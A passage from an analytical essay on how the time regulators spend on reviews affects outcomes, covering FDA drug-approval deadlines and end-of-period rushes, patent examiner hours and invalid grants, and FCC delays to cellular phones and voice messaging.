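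Carpenter and colleagues tried to deal with the problem in their 2012 study by matching deadline drugs to similar drugs approved at other times. They also compared the deadline drugs with drugs that the FDA had approved after a similar length of review before 1992, when there was no deadline. Both checks supported the main result. The second is more useful because it compares drugs at the same stage of review, but the drugs come from different decades, and doctors and regulators have become better at detecting side effects over time.

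There is strong evidence that deadlines changed the timing of approvals, and moderate evidence that they made approvals less safe. Neither study included drugs that the FDA never approved, so neither could show whether deadlines also led reviewers to turn down good drugs that they had no time to finish assessing.

### Approvals before holidays and at the end of the month

If time pressure is the problem, it should also cause trouble where there is no official deadline. Cohen and colleagues looked for this in approvals from the United States, the European Union, Britain, Japan, China and South Korea. December accounted for 15 per cent of American approvals and 21 per cent of those elsewhere, compared with the 8 per cent or so expected if approvals were spread evenly across the year. American officials also approved 45.5 per cent more drugs in the last ten days of a month than in an earlier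 ten-day period.

Approvals rose in the week before Thanksgiving only in the United States. They rose before the Lunar New Year in the Asian countries but not in the United States or Europe. Official deadlines cannot explain this pattern, because they run from the date of each application and differ between countries. The FDA's reporting year ends in September, so a push to improve its annual figures would not raise approvals in December. Cohen and colleagues conclude that officials like to finish pending work before a break. Other researchers have found similar surges in courts, patent offices and government spending.

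Cohen and colleagues then counted adverse-event reports, which doctors, patients and companies file when they suspect that a drug has caused harm. Drugs approved in December had about 20 per cent more reports than comparable drugs, in both the United States and the European Union. Drugs approved at the end of a month had a similar increase in the United States, but only about 8 per cent more reports in the European Union. In the United States, drugs approved in the week before Thanksgiving had more than twice as many reports as others.

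The American results held up after Cohen and colleagues adjusted for the number of prescriptions, which was necessary because a popular drug will attract more reports even if it is safe. Drugs approved in December were no more novel than others, and companies did not seem to time their applications to get a December decision. The increase in reports was also larger in years when officials left more of their approvals until December, as one would expect if workload mattered.

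One result in the appendix is harder to explain by haste. American officials have no obvious reason to hurry before the Lunar New Year, so drugs they approve that week should look normal. They did when Cohen and colleagues counted all reports. But the American drugs approved that week had about two-thirds more serious reports than others, and about two-thirds more deaths, and these differences were statistically significant. Something besides haste may explain part of the pattern.

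The study also raises the question of why a hurried official would approve a drug rather than refuse it. Dickinson argued that officials prefer caution because the public blames them for harmful drugs. Cohen and colleagues describe pressures to approve. Agencies advertise how many drugs they approve, companies and patients object to a refusal immediately, and any harm from an approval usually appears much later. Both accounts may be right. Fear of blame could make officials slow for most of the year, and the wish to finish could make them lenient at the end.

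Cohen and colleagues estimate that rushed review costs between 1,400 and 9,000 lives a year in the United States and the European Union. For the lower figure, they start with 77 December approvals a year and about 1,200 adverse-event reports for a typical drug. A 20 per cent increase in reports gives roughly 18,500 extra, and about 7.6 per cent of American reports involve a death. The calculation treats all of those deaths as caused by the drug, which the reports can't establish, but many adverse events also go unreported. The estimate suggests only that the harm could be large.

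One of two proposed remedies is to smooth approvals over the year, for example by capping an agency's approvals in any month at twice its monthly average over the previous 11 months. That cap would do little in the United States, where December approvals already average just under twice those of other months, but it would have more effect in the other countries, where the ratio is nearly three. Smoothing approvals across months would also not reduce the rush at the end of each month.

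The other remedy is a "holding tank", in which officials would set aside drugs approved just before a holiday or at the end of a month and check them again before they went on sale, perhaps in early January. This would directly address the suspect approvals and delay most of them only briefly, but it would work only if the agency had staff free to do a real second check.

### Weighing the harm against earlier access

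Faster approval helps patients who would otherwise have waited for an effective drug. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the deadlines may have done more good than harm, and Cohen and colleagues say they could not measure the benefits. If regulators are normally too cautious, a looser review might be an improvement, though that would not justify loosening it only in December.

If the deadlines caused the whole difference between the two groups in the corrected 2008 figures, they led to about nine additional drugs with a severe safety problem between 1993 and 2005. Meanwhile, the average review became 14 months shorter, which affected hundreds of drugs. Many drugs with a black-box warning stay on the market because they still help some patients.

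Even nine drugs could cause great harm. In FDA data for 1996 to 2006, Carpenter and colleagues found that each safety withdrawal was associated with nearly 30,000 additional reports of adverse events involving a death, though these reports do not show that the drug was responsible. Whether faster approval did more good than harm depends heavily on which drugs arrived sooner. Providing the first treatment for a fatal disease a year earlier could save many lives, whereas providing another version of an existing medicine earlier might save none.

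The 1992 law also brought in more reviewers, and extra staff can shorten a queue without anyone having to rush, so the deadlines should not get all the credit for what the law achieved. A fairer test would compare the law with an alternative that had the same fees but looser deadlines. Carpenter favoured something like this alternative in 2008, when he said that Congress should rely less on deadlines and more on a large increase in staff.

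In 2007, Congress passed a law that gave the FDA 180 days to answer certain petitions about generic drugs but provided no money for the extra work. The FDA's commissioner, Andrew von Eschenbach, warned that the agency might have to neglect some of its existing duties to comply.

### Shorter reviews with fewer staff

In 2025 the FDA lost many of its reviewers and gave some of those who remained a much shorter deadline. About 3,500 employees left in that year's staff cuts (Eglovitch 2026, *DIA*). By early 2026, the drug centre had lost nearly 20 per cent of its staff to layoffs, buyouts, retirements and resignations (Star Tribune, *Takeaways from the AP's report on turmoil surrounding the FDA's new fast-track*). In November 2026 the agency still had more than 1,000 vacancies and was waiting for the Senate to confirm a new commissioner (Bilodeau 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*).

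The new deadline came from the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher programme, which Marty Makary, then the commissioner, announced in June 2025. The programme aimed to cut reviews from 10–12 months to one or two (McGovern, 2026, *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*). A drug could qualify by meeting a large unmet medical need, for example, but also by being affordable or made in the United States. Companies could submit parts of an application early and had more contact with reviewers. A council of senior officials discussed each drug before the drug centre made the final decision, and the legal standard for approval stayed the same.

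Unlike the 1992 deal, the programme charged no extra fee, so the agency had to take reviewers away from other work. According to BioPharm International's *Risks, Resource Strain, and Trade-Offs in FDA's CNPV Pilot Program*, companies also had to submit a proposed label at least 60 days before the formal application, when reviewers might not yet understand the drug well enough to judge the label. Carpenter and colleagues suspected that labelling suffered even under much longer deadlines.

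The advocacy group CSPI (2026), which opposes the programme, found further signs of strain. The council could receive its background papers as little as three days before it met, and it met only one or two weeks before the target decision date. News reports said that the dermatology division had to work exclusively on one voucher drug and still asked for more time. Officials told staff reviewing an obesity pill that they could skip certain steps, according to PBS's *FDA's new expedited drug program raises legal questions and concerns*.

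Peter Stein, who ran the FDA's Office of New Drugs from 2018 until the 2025 cuts, told an industry meeting in June 2026 that the timetable was almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers". He said that companies spend 7 to 12 years developing a drug, so it is reasonable for the agency to spend some months reviewing it, but unreasonable to finish in two. He also objected to letting senior officials with little drug-review experience make the decision. Stein lost his job under the administration that created the programme, but other specialists shared his concern, including Aaron Kesselheim, a professor at Harvard Medical School, who said that a review of one to two months had no scientific precedent.

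Supporters could point to the time the programme saved. It reduced what Kate Rawson, an editor at Prevision Policy, called the "administrative dead space" between the end of a trial and the application. By November 2026 the FDA had awarded 22 vouchers and approved 12 of the drugs, several of them at least eight months sooner than it otherwise would have. Lawrence Liberti, who studies drug regulation at the University of Southern California, said his research showed that the FDA's fast pathways, including this one, shorten reviews.

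The length of the reviews depends on when one starts counting. The FDA reported times of one to two months. CSPI found that the first seven drugs took an average of 102 days from voucher announcement to approval. One took three days, presumably because its review was nearly finished when it got the voucher, and the other six averaged 119. Neither method shows clearly how much time the vouchers saved, because at least nine of the 22 drugs were already in another of the FDA's fast-track or special programmes.

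Reviewers sometimes resisted the pressure. Reuters reported that the agency had delayed several voucher drugs, which two regulatory experts found reassuring. The delays suggest that the one-to-two-month target was less binding than the 1992 deadlines, which were backed by fee money.

The programme's critics worried about political influence as much as speed. According to CSPI, ten of the 22 drugs came from companies that had made pricing deals with the White House. Political pressure could also lead the agency to refuse a drug it should approve. BioCentury (2026) reports that in June 2026 the acting head of the drug centre, Michael Davis, wrote in a memo that his predecessor had repeatedly overruled career scientists to block an approval and had not documented the evidence for doing so. Davis said the voucher process had made this kind of intervention easier. A slower timetable would not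 have prevented it, but might have given staff more time to object.

The agency has awarded no vouchers since Makary left in May 2026. On 12 November, Reuters reported that the agency had shelved the programme. One source said companies could still submit applications, but these would not advance. The health department denied this and said the pilot was continuing while officials considered feedback from a public hearing. Even so, the programme has lost much of what made it distinctive, because the council no longer meets and career scientists again control the timetable for the nine drugs still waiting. Holly Fernandez Lynch, a health policy professor at the University of Pennsylvania, called the programme "the worst of both worlds" (Kuntz, 2026, *FDA Shelves Fast-Track Drug Review Initiative*). She thought it combined a serious risk of political influence with limited benefit, because many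 of the drugs might have qualified for other fast pathways.

There is almost no evidence yet about whether the voucher drugs are less safe. The FDA approved the first only in December 2025, and serious side effects can take years to emerge. Twelve drugs are also too few to show much. At the rates in Carpenter's corrected study, about two of them would eventually have a severe safety problem if faster review tripled the risk, and probably one or none if it made no difference. CSPI cites a study in which drugs approved through earlier fast-track programmes between 1997 and 2014 had a 38 per cent higher rate of safety-related label changes than other drugs. But those programmes are mainly for serious diseases, where companies often test a drug on fewer patients, so faster review may not be the cause.

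## Patent examiners who get less time per application

The drug studies compared drugs that may have differed in ways nobody recorded. Patents allow a cleaner test, because the US Patent and Trademark Office cuts the hours allotted for each application whenever it promotes an examiner to a higher pay grade. Researchers can therefore compare the same examiner's decisions before and after the cut.

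### What examiners do with their hours

To qualify for a patent, an invention must be new and not obvious to a specialist. The examiner searches the "prior art" (earlier patents and other publications) and compares it with what the applicant claims to have invented. One earlier document that covers the whole invention is enough to show it isn't new. Showing that it is obvious usually takes longer, because the examiner must piece together several documents and explain why a specialist would have combined them.

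US law presumes that an application meets the requirements, so an examiner must grant the patent unless they can find and explain a reason to reject it. Time pressure should mainly lead examiners to grant patents they should have rejected. At the FDA, by contrast, the company has to show that its product meets the requirements, so an unfinished review can also end in refusal or delay.

Examiners spend an average of 19 hours on each application, including the search, the written rejections and the exchanges with the applicant's lawyer. The patent office sets the time allowed according to the technical field and the examiner's grade on the General Schedule (GS), the federal pay scale. Each promotion cuts the allowance by about 10 to 15 per cent. The allowances have barely changed since 1976, except that the office gave every examiner two more hours per application in 2010. When a new technology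 appears, the office sets an allowance for it and then changes it little.

### Following the same examiner across promotions

The law professors Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman, in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (2017), collected records of 1.4 million applications filed from March 2001 onwards and decided by July 2012. They used freedom-of-information requests to get staff rosters, which gave them the grade and experience of about 9,000 examiners. Their model works roughly like this:

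Chance of a grant = examiner's usual tendency + effect of the year + effect of the grade + effect of experience

Accounting for each examiner's usual leniency prevents naturally lenient examiners who reach high grades from distorting the result. Supervisors also assign applications roughly at random within small groups of examiners who cover the same technology, so promoted examiners should not receive better applications. To check this, Frakes and Wasserman looked at whether the share of applications from large companies, or with earlier foreign filings, changed with examiner grade, and found that it hardly did.

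The table shows the hours allotted in a simple field and a complex one, along with the estimated rise in an examiner's grant rate since GS-7.

| Grade | Hours, compound tools | Hours, artificial intelligence | Rise in grant rate (percentage points) | Rise after separating out experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 19.7 | 45.1 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 17.3 | 39.5 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| GS-11 | 15.3 | 35.1 | 7.7 | 3.3 |
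| GS-12 | 13.8 | 31.6 | 11.5 | 4.9 |
| GS-13 | 12.0 | 27.5 | 14.8 | 6.6 |
| GS-13, partial authority to sign | 11.0 | 25.3 | 16.8 | 8.4 |
| GS-14 | 10.2 | 23.4 | 18.6 | 10.3 |

Halving the time per application therefore raised the grant rate by about 10 to 19 percentage points, or 15 to 28 per cent. Other accounts differ slightly, including the researchers' own policy proposal, *Decreasing the Patent Office's Incentives to Grant Invalid Patents* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017), which puts the increase at 13 to 29 per cent. If every examiner had as much time as those at GS-7, the office would grant roughly 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year.

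The timing suggests that the lost hours were responsible. An examiner's grant rate jumped at each promotion, then eventually fell during the years at that grade. By the ninth year at GS-14, it was more than 5 points below where it had started. Examiners apparently got better at finding reasons to reject applications, until the next promotion cut their time to do so. Higher pay is an unlikely explanation, because examiners also received rises within a grade, when their hours stayed the same.

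Reduced supervision is harder to rule out as an explanation. At the top two steps, examiners gain authority to sign off their own work, so they might grant more patents because nobody is checking. Grant rates also rose at the earlier promotions, which didn't formally change supervision, but supervisors may have informally relaxed their checks.

### Were the extra patents mistakes?

Senior examiners' higher grant rate would be harmless if junior examiners were rejecting good applications, so Frakes and Wasserman looked at how the examiners worked. Obviousness rejections, which take the most time, fell by about 5 percentage points as a share of all rejections between GS-7 and GS-14. The share of prior art citations in granted patents that came from examiners also fell by about 5 points, but by only 2 after separating out experience. This drop suggests that examiners searched less, though the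 measure is crude because applicants also supply citations.

The European and Japanese patent offices provide a better test because they apply similar standards but spend more on each application. Frakes and Wasserman identified 172,103 US patents whose owners had also applied to both offices. Patents that examiners granted at GS-14 were 7 percentage points less likely to be granted by both foreign offices than those granted at GS-7.

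The seven-point drop is an average over all the patents, most of which the examiner would have granted anyway, so it understates how much worse the extra patents are. Suppose an examiner goes from granting 60 of every 100 applications to granting 70, and the share that succeeds abroad falls from 48 to 41 per cent. About 29 patents succeed abroad in either case, so almost none of the extra ten do. If the examiner instead grants 79, using the higher estimate of the effect, about one in five of the extra patents succeeds abroad. These figures are only rough illustrations, because inventions that companies try to patent in three places are not typical. The foreign offices also make mistakes, so a refusal there does not prove that a US patent is invalid. But the comparison makes it unlikely that the extra grants were mostly good patents that junior examiners had been wrongly rejecting.

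### Patents on drugs

A later study, *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2020), used the exact dates of examiners' promotions to examine patents on approved drugs. Companies usually patent a drug's active ingredient first and later seek "secondary" patents on features such as the dose or the way patients take it. Examiners can search for a chemical structure fairly easily, but deciding whether a slow-release version of a known drug is obvious takes more judgement.

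Time should therefore matter more for secondary patents, and it did. In the year after a promotion, the share of an examiner's secondary patents that the European office also allowed was 9.7 percentage points lower than in the year before. The share for active-ingredient patents fell by only 2.3 points, which could be due to chance. Both shares had been roughly flat before the promotions. The share for secondary patents rose after the 2010 reform gave every examiner two more hours. The reform is useful evidence because it didn't also change examiners' rank or supervision.

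In the quarterly figures, success rates gradually returned to their earlier level after several quarters, so examiners may partly adapt to having less time. They may also have relaxed briefly after being promoted, though that does not easily explain the effect of the 2010 reform.

### The case for rational ignorance

The legal scholar Mark Lemley argued in 2001 that the patent office was right not to examine applications too closely, and called this "rational ignorance". Few patents ever earn money or end up in court, so careful examination of every application would mostly be wasted. Lemley thought it would be cheaper to let courts examine the few that matter.

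Lemley had to guess some of the numbers. Frakes and Wasserman (2019), in *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, replaced the guesses with estimates from their promotion data. Lemley had assumed that doubling examiners' time would cut both the number of patents and the cost of litigation by 10 per cent. Frakes and Wasserman estimated cuts of 27 and 44 per cent. They put the cost of doubling the time at about $660 million a year and the savings at $904 million:

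- **Lawsuits:** $491 million.
- **Challenges at the Patent Trial and Appeal Board**, a tribunal within the patent office that can cancel patents: $112 million.
- **Applicants' legal fees:** $301 million, because better first reviews should mean fewer rounds of argument.

The result depends on including legal fees, because the savings without them are $603 million, less than the cost. One review of the article, on the legal scholarship site Jotwell, raises the question of whether more time leads to fewer rounds and whether the office could hire enough examiners of similar quality. But the estimate leaves out the harm that invalid patents do to consumers and competitors, which could be much larger than the legal fees. The case for giving examiners some extra time is therefore stronger than the case for exactly doubling their time.

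Lemley later returned to the question in *What Litigators Can Teach the Patent Office About Pharmaceutical Patents* (Tu and Lemley 2022), which studied 328 court cases involving 632 drug patents. Judges invalidated 142 of the patents. Examiners already had more time for drug patents than for most others, yet they often copied rejections from one related application to the next. Tu and Lemley concluded that more time alone would not help much. They proposed instead that companies declare their important drug patents in advance and that a specialist unit examine those.

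Copying shows that examiners can waste extra time. But Tu and Lemley did not observe what the same examiners did with fewer hours, so their study is weaker evidence about the effect of time than the promotion studies are. Their proposal is also a form of triage, and it avoids the usual difficulty of knowing early which files matter. Applicants appear to know this already, since their handling of the patents that later went to court was different from the start.

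### When someone can correct the mistake later

Rational ignorance works only if somebody finds and reverses the important errors before they do much damage. Applicants can deal with many false refusals themselves, because US rules let them keep refiling a rejected application, but a false approval stands until someone else pays to challenge it. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that an average patent lawsuit costs about $540,000, so a small firm may prefer to pay for a licence it doesn't need or drop its product.

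A drug patent granted in error can do a lot of damage before the error is corrected. The FDA lists the patents that drug companies submit without checking whether the listings are correct. If a generic drug maker challenges a listed patent and the owner promptly sues, the FDA generally cannot approve the generic for up to 30 months while the case continues. According to Tu and Lemley, this block stays in place even if the generic drug maker wins at the appeal board. More than half of the challenges may end in settlements, many of which keep the generic off the market for longer.

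Even so, the courts correct many of the examiners' mistakes. Frakes and Wasserman modelled giving examiners 50 per cent more time for secondary drug patents. On average, a drug's last patent would expire 162 days earlier, but litigation would have achieved 68 per cent of that anyway, leaving a gain of about 52 days. The reform would cost about $20 million a year and save an estimated $32 million in litigation. Patients and insurers would save far more through earlier competition, though lower profits might discourage companies from developing some new drugs.

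Courts probably correct fewer patent errors outside the drug industry. Generic drug makers have an unusually strong reason to sue, because the first to challenge a patent can win 180 days without competition from other generics. When a bad patent would mainly harm many small firms or scattered consumers, each may lose too little to justify a lawsuit, so careful examination matters more.

### The backlog in 2025 and 2026

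The number of patent applications waiting for a first examination grew from 576,103 in 2020 to 837,928 in January 2025, according to IPWatchdog's *Squires Emphasizes AI, Dubs Inherited Backlog ‘An Absolute Dumpster Fire’* (2025). The patent office's director, John Squires (2026), testified that it had fallen to 788,229 by the end of the 2025 fiscal year, and set a target of about 688,000 for the end of the next. By 6 April 2026, just over halfway through that year, it was 776,995 (IPO's *USPTO Reports Progress on Patent Application Backlog Reduction* (2026)). The office was now examining new applications faster than they arrived, but it had cut the backlog by only about 11,000 of the planned 100,000.

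The average wait for a first decision rose from 20.5 months in January 2025 to 22.2 months in February 2026. The rise may partly reflect the patent office's progress in clearing its oldest applications, because it counts an application's wait only when it issues that decision.

Some of the work also moved to another queue. Requests to continue examining an application after a rejection have "ballooned", partly because of the drive to clear new applications (Law360's *USPTO Is Seeing A Rise In Continued Examination Requests*). These applications have already had a first decision, so they do not appear in the headline backlog.

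As part of its drive to reduce the backlog, the patent office limited examiners' credit for talking to applicants to a single one-hour interview per round, so that they would concentrate on issuing decisions, according to Sughrue's *USPTO Update Eleven Months into the New Administration* (2025). In November 2026, Congress's auditors at the GAO warned that the drive put examination quality and staff retention at risk (*Patent Backlog Reduction Efforts Pose Risks to Examiner Retention and Examination Quality*). Heavier workloads may already have led more examiners to leave, according to MLex's *GAO says USPTO backlog reduction efforts threaten quality, examiner retention*. If so, the office risks losing the staff it needs to keep reducing the backlog.

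### AI search tools

The office hopes that AI will relieve some of this pressure. Crowell's *Director Squires Revamps the Workings of the US Patent Office* describes a pilot scheme that, since October 2025, has let applicants pay up to $450 for an automated search of the prior art before the examiner's first decision. Squires has justified such tools by noting that the appeal board found errors in 68 per cent of the patents it reviewed. That figure is weak evidence about patents in general, because challengers pick the ones they expect to defeat.

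By October 2026 the office was also looking at AI agents for examiners. Barry Schindler, the acting commissioner for patents, said the agents could shorten review to one year because examiners could "pick up the phone and have conversations" (Graham (2026), in *USPTO looks to AI agents to ease examiner workloads*). The one-year figure is a forecast, and his reasoning is somewhat at odds with the recent cut in the credit examiners get for interviews.

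Better searches might help. In the drug-patent study, promotions seemed to do less harm when the European office had acted first, so the US examiner might have had its search report. A good AI search could save time in the same way, although the examiner would still have to judge whether the invention was obvious. The benefit to quality would also shrink if the office responded by cutting examiners' time per application again.

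The pilot may not settle the question, because applicants choose whether to join and those who do may differ from those who don't. The Jotwell review criticised earlier pilots for not selecting participants at random from the applicants who wanted to take part. The office could select them at random here, then compare rejections and later success at foreign patent offices between the volunteers it selected and those it didn't.

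## Cellular telephones and the cost of slow approval

The drug and patent studies mainly measured harm from reviews that were too quick. Harm from slow review is harder to measure because a service not yet on sale has no customers to count. The economist Jerry Hausman estimated this harm for cellular phones and voice messaging, two telephone services that reached Americans years late. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses radio spectrum and regulates telephone service between states, caused much of the delay. For most of the delay, the agency dealt mainly with one company, AT&T, which owned the main long-distance network and most of the country's local telephone lines.

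### Fifteen years of decisions about cellular service

A cellular network divides a city into small areas with a transmitter in each, so that many callers can use the same frequencies at once. AT&T's Bell Labs invented the technology, and Hausman (1997) argues in *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications* that it was ready for use by the early 1970s.

The FCC had begun looking for more mobile telephone spectrum in 1968, but it could not decide who should have it. AT&T wanted a single operator in each city, arguing that one large network would use the spectrum more efficiently. Its would-be rivals, such as paging companies, wanted the FCC to exclude AT&T because cellular phones might one day compete with AT&T's monopoly on local lines. The FCC favoured a single operator in 1974 and 1975, but in 1981 it settled on two in each area.

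Choosing the operators took more time. One licence in each area went to the local telephone company. For the other, the FCC planned hearings at which applicants would argue over who had the best proposal. *Estimating the Costs of Telecommunications Regulation* (Huber, Mathew and Thorne, 1997) cites a 1985 FCC staff paper, which found that a hearing typically delayed a licence by 18 months. The staff paper put the cost at $130,000 for each applicant, $20,000 for the government and $90,000 in lost licence value. It did not count the cost to customers waiting for the service, which is far larger in Hausman's estimates.

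As the legal disputes multiplied, the FCC encouraged applicants to form partnerships, and it later used lotteries for smaller cities and rural areas. The first American service opened in Chicago in late 1983. Even then, few people knew how large the market would become. When the courts were breaking up AT&T in the early 1980s, the company predicted about 1 million cellular subscribers by 1999, but there were already 42 million by the end of 1996.

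### Voice messaging and two sets of rules

In 1981 AT&T asked the FCC for permission to offer voice messaging, which stores callers' messages in the telephone network so that customers don't need an answering machine. FCC rules required AT&T to keep computer-based services separate from its ordinary telephone business so that it wouldn't charge some of their cost to telephone customers, who had no other supplier. The risk of this cross-subsidy was real, because regulators let AT&T set telephone rates that covered its costs plus a permitted profit.

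AT&T wanted an exemption because its equipment combined the two services. It said a separate system would be expensive and take three years to introduce. The FCC gave little weight to the extra cost and refused because separation was "technically possible".

A few months later, a court settlement split off AT&T's local telephone companies, known as the Bell companies, and barred them from offering "information services", which included voice messaging. The FCC changed its mind in 1986, but the court did not lift its own ban until 1988. Most customers could not buy voice messaging until about 1990. The FCC had expected other firms to serve homes and small businesses in the meantime, but none did.

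Hausman puts the delay at about ten years in one place and at five to seven in another. The longer figure runs from AT&T's first proposals in the late 1970s, and the shorter one from when the service would probably have started.

### How to value a service that nobody could buy

Hausman's method comes from the British economist John Hicks, who suggested in 1940 that a product not yet on sale is like one with a price so high that nobody buys it. If economists can estimate that price, they can work out how much customers gain when the product goes on sale at a lower one. For voice messaging, the simplest version has three steps:

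1. **Estimate how demand responds to price.** Using sales in 18 states between 1991 and 1994, Hausman estimated that a 1 per cent rise in price reduced subscriptions by about 1.6 per cent.
2. **Find the price at which nobody would subscribe.** The average price was about $8 a month. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, the last subscriber gives up at about $13.
3. **Add up the gains.** The keenest subscriber would have paid $13, so gains $5 a month. The least keen gains almost nothing. The average gain is $2.50 a month, or $30 a year, which comes to $480 million for 16 million subscribers.

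This total is the consumer surplus, the difference between what customers would have paid and what they did pay. If a regulator keeps the service off the market for a year, customers lose all of it. A price that is somewhat too high does much less damage. In the same example, raising the price from $8 to $9 would drive away a fifth of subscribers and reduce the surplus by about $173 million, most of which would go to the company as extra revenue. Hausman and Sidak (2014), in *Telecommunications Regulation*, therefore argue that regulators worried too much about distorted prices and too little about blocked services.

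Hausman's main estimate for voice messaging is higher, at $1.27 billion for 1994. It uses a demand curve that never reaches zero, so it assumes that a few customers would pay very high prices. The choice of curve matters a great deal, because the data cover only prices between $2.80 and $11 a month. The estimate is also imprecise, as its standard error implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly $0.1 billion to $2.5 billion.

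Ariel Pakes, an economist whose comments appeared with Hausman's paper, trusted the straight-line calculation more than the elaborate one. He thought it reasonable that the most eager customer would pay at least $5 more than the going price for a service that did more than an answering machine and never broke down. He also noted that regulators could not have used Hausman's method at the time, because it requires sales figures from after the launch. Economists can sometimes predict demand from a new product's features instead, but this is often difficult.

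Huber and colleagues estimate that the restrictions on voice messaging cost the economy about $600 million a year. They multiplied 10 million mailboxes by roughly $5 a month, which measures total sales rather than the benefit to customers. Customers would otherwise have spent some of that money on answering machines. Huber's co-author John Thorne was a lawyer at Bell Atlantic, which had wanted to sell the service.

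### The estimates for cellular service

Hausman applied the same approach to cellular phones, using data from the 30 largest metropolitan areas between 1989 and 1993. Cellular phones had many more customers, and they were less sensitive to price. He estimated the benefit at $24 billion a year assuming the demand curve is a straight line, and about $50 billion assuming it bends.

To estimate the cost of the delay, he imagined that by 1983 Americans had already had cellular service for ten years. The table gives the value they would have received from it in 1983 under different assumptions.

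| Assumption about service in 1983 | Value lost that year (1994 dollars) |
|---|---|
| Same price and demand as in 1994 | $49.8 billion |
| Price 50 per cent higher, with fewer customers as a result | $33.5 billion |
| Price 50 per cent higher and demand only half as strong | $16.7 billion |

Hausman concluded that consumers lost nearly $100 billion over the whole delay, including more than $25 billion in one year. He does not show how the annual losses add up to that total. The total averages about $10 billion a year over ten years, so he presumably assumed much smaller losses in the early years, when few people would have had a cellular phone. Jeffrey Rohlfs and two colleagues had earlier estimated the total at about $85 billion.

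Later accounts sometimes quote a larger annual figure. The economist Robert Crandall, writing in Regulation magazine (2002), says Hausman put the cost at up to $50 billion in one year. That figure is in the top row of the table and rests on the assumption that cellular phones in 1983 could have been as cheap and popular as they were in 1994. Crandall also gives $5 billion a year for voice messaging, about four times Hausman's figure. He may have mistaken a multi-year total for an annual cost.

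### Was the technology ready, and at what price?

The ten-year delay is the weakest part of the cellular estimate. Japan's first commercial network opened in 1979 and Scandinavia's in 1981, so the United States was only two to four years behind the first countries to offer the service. Their telephone authorities may have been slow too, and a working American network might have encouraged them to start sooner. But no country had a commercial service before 1979, which makes it hard to be confident that Americans could have had one in 1973.

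An early service would also have been expensive. Gregory Rosston, then the FCC's deputy chief economist, noted in his comments on the paper that a handset cost $2,600 in 1983 and $250 in 1991. The price of one type of telephone switch fell from $200 to $70 a line between 1989 and 1996. Other costs, such as renting sites for transmitters, would have changed less, but Rosston thought an extra 50 per cent was probably far too little.

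High prices would have reduced demand as well as the benefit to each customer. By 1994 cellular service had been on sale for 11 years and had gained from 11 years of progress in computer chips. A service launched in 1973 would have had ten years on the market by 1983, but without those later improvements in chips. The estimate in the bottom row of the table is therefore the most realistic of the three, and even that may be too high.

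Even if the delay lasted only three years and cost $2 billion a year, it would have cost $6 billion in total, far more than anyone spent on the hearings. Pakes found Hausman's lower estimate of the annual benefit believable and called the paper a "wake-up" call for the FCC.

### What the delay protected

Hausman compares what happened with a world in which the same services arrived sooner. Rosston objected that the FCC's decisions in 1974 and 1975 would have created a monopoly, so a faster FCC might have given Americans an earlier but worse market. He argued that some of the delay gave the agency time to learn.

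If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, and each extra customer costs the same to serve, an unregulated monopoly gives consumers a quarter of the benefit they would get from full competition. Ten years of monopoly would then be worth as much to them as two and a half years of competition. Waiting ten years for a competitive market would be worthwhile if an early monopoly would otherwise have lasted more than about three years after those ten.

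However, the FCC licensed only two firms in each area, so the market was not fully competitive and consumers gained less from waiting. According to Crandall, stronger competition came after 1993, when Congress required the FCC to auction spectrum. Six national operators emerged, and peak prices fell from 50 cents a minute to between 10 and 15 cents. The FCC could also have licensed one operator early and added others later, although the first might have fought to keep its monopoly.

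The launch provides some evidence on whether holding one company back helps its rivals. Telephone companies usually started cellular service a year or two before the second licence holder, but in Boston and Washington regulators made the telephone company wait so that both could start together. Hausman found that the head start did no lasting harm elsewhere. The second company could resell the telephone company's service until its own network was ready, and by 1996 it had more subscribers in many cities. Customers in Boston and Washington therefore seem to have gained little by waiting.

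For voice messaging, the FCC was trying to prevent a cross-subsidy. Hausman calculated that the cross-subsidy would have caused a loss of less than $100,000, compared with more than $1 billion in benefits from the service. His estimate of the loss is small because few people give up their telephone when the bill rises slightly. But it counts only the value lost when people buy less, not the extra money that everyone else pays. Rosston warned that these payments could be large.

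Rosston also suggested that the FCC may have withheld permission in order to press the Bell companies to open their local networks to competitors. Hausman replied that this treated consumers as pawns. Neither estimated what more open networks would have been worth. Both had some stake, since Rosston worked for the FCC and Hausman had testified for local telephone companies in a related case. Pakes suspected that Hausman's figure for voice messaging was too low, because selling the service might have given telephone companies a reason to cut their other prices. He also criticised Hausman for not considering whether the delay had any benefits.

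### More services under lighter rules

Cellular phones and voice messaging were both great successes, so the cost of delaying them is a poor guide to the cost of delaying an ordinary new service. Many telephone services failed, including the Picturephone, which AT&T and its rival MCI were still trying to sell in the 1990s. The economist James Prieger avoided the problem of studying only successes by counting new services in general.

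*Regulation, Innovation, and the Introduction of New Telecommunications Services* (Prieger, 2002) uses a period when the FCC temporarily relaxed its rules. Prieger's model estimates how often companies created new services and how long regulation delayed each one. During the relaxed period, companies created 60 to 99 per cent more services than the model predicts they would have under the stricter rules. Without the stricter rules, they would have introduced 62 per cent more services over the whole study period.

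*A model for regulated product innovation and introduction with application to telecommunications* also compared two ways of regulating what companies earned. Older rules limited a company's profits, while newer "price caps" limited its prices according to inflation and expected productivity gains. Companies created more services under price caps. This may have as much to do with incentives as with the speed of approval, because a company whose profits are capped has less to gain from a successful new service.

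Slow approval can also discourage companies from applying. *Product Innovation, Signaling, and Endogenous Regulatory Delay* (Prieger 2007) argues that a company that expects a long review will introduce its product later. If development is getting cheaper each year, for example, the company gains little by paying for it now and then waiting a year for permission to sell. The total delay is then longer than the review, so a regulator that measures only the time from application to approval will underestimate the harm. In Prieger's model, a company can also show by its timing that delay would be especially costly, and the regulator responds by moving faster. The theory is consistent with data from a few Midwestern states.

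These studies measure the number of services better than their value, because they count a minor calling feature the same as voice messaging. They also depend on a model of what companies would have done under different rules. But the effects are large, and lighter review carried less risk here than it would for medicines, because a telephone company can withdraw an unpopular calling feature without having injured anyone.

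### The Computer Inquiries

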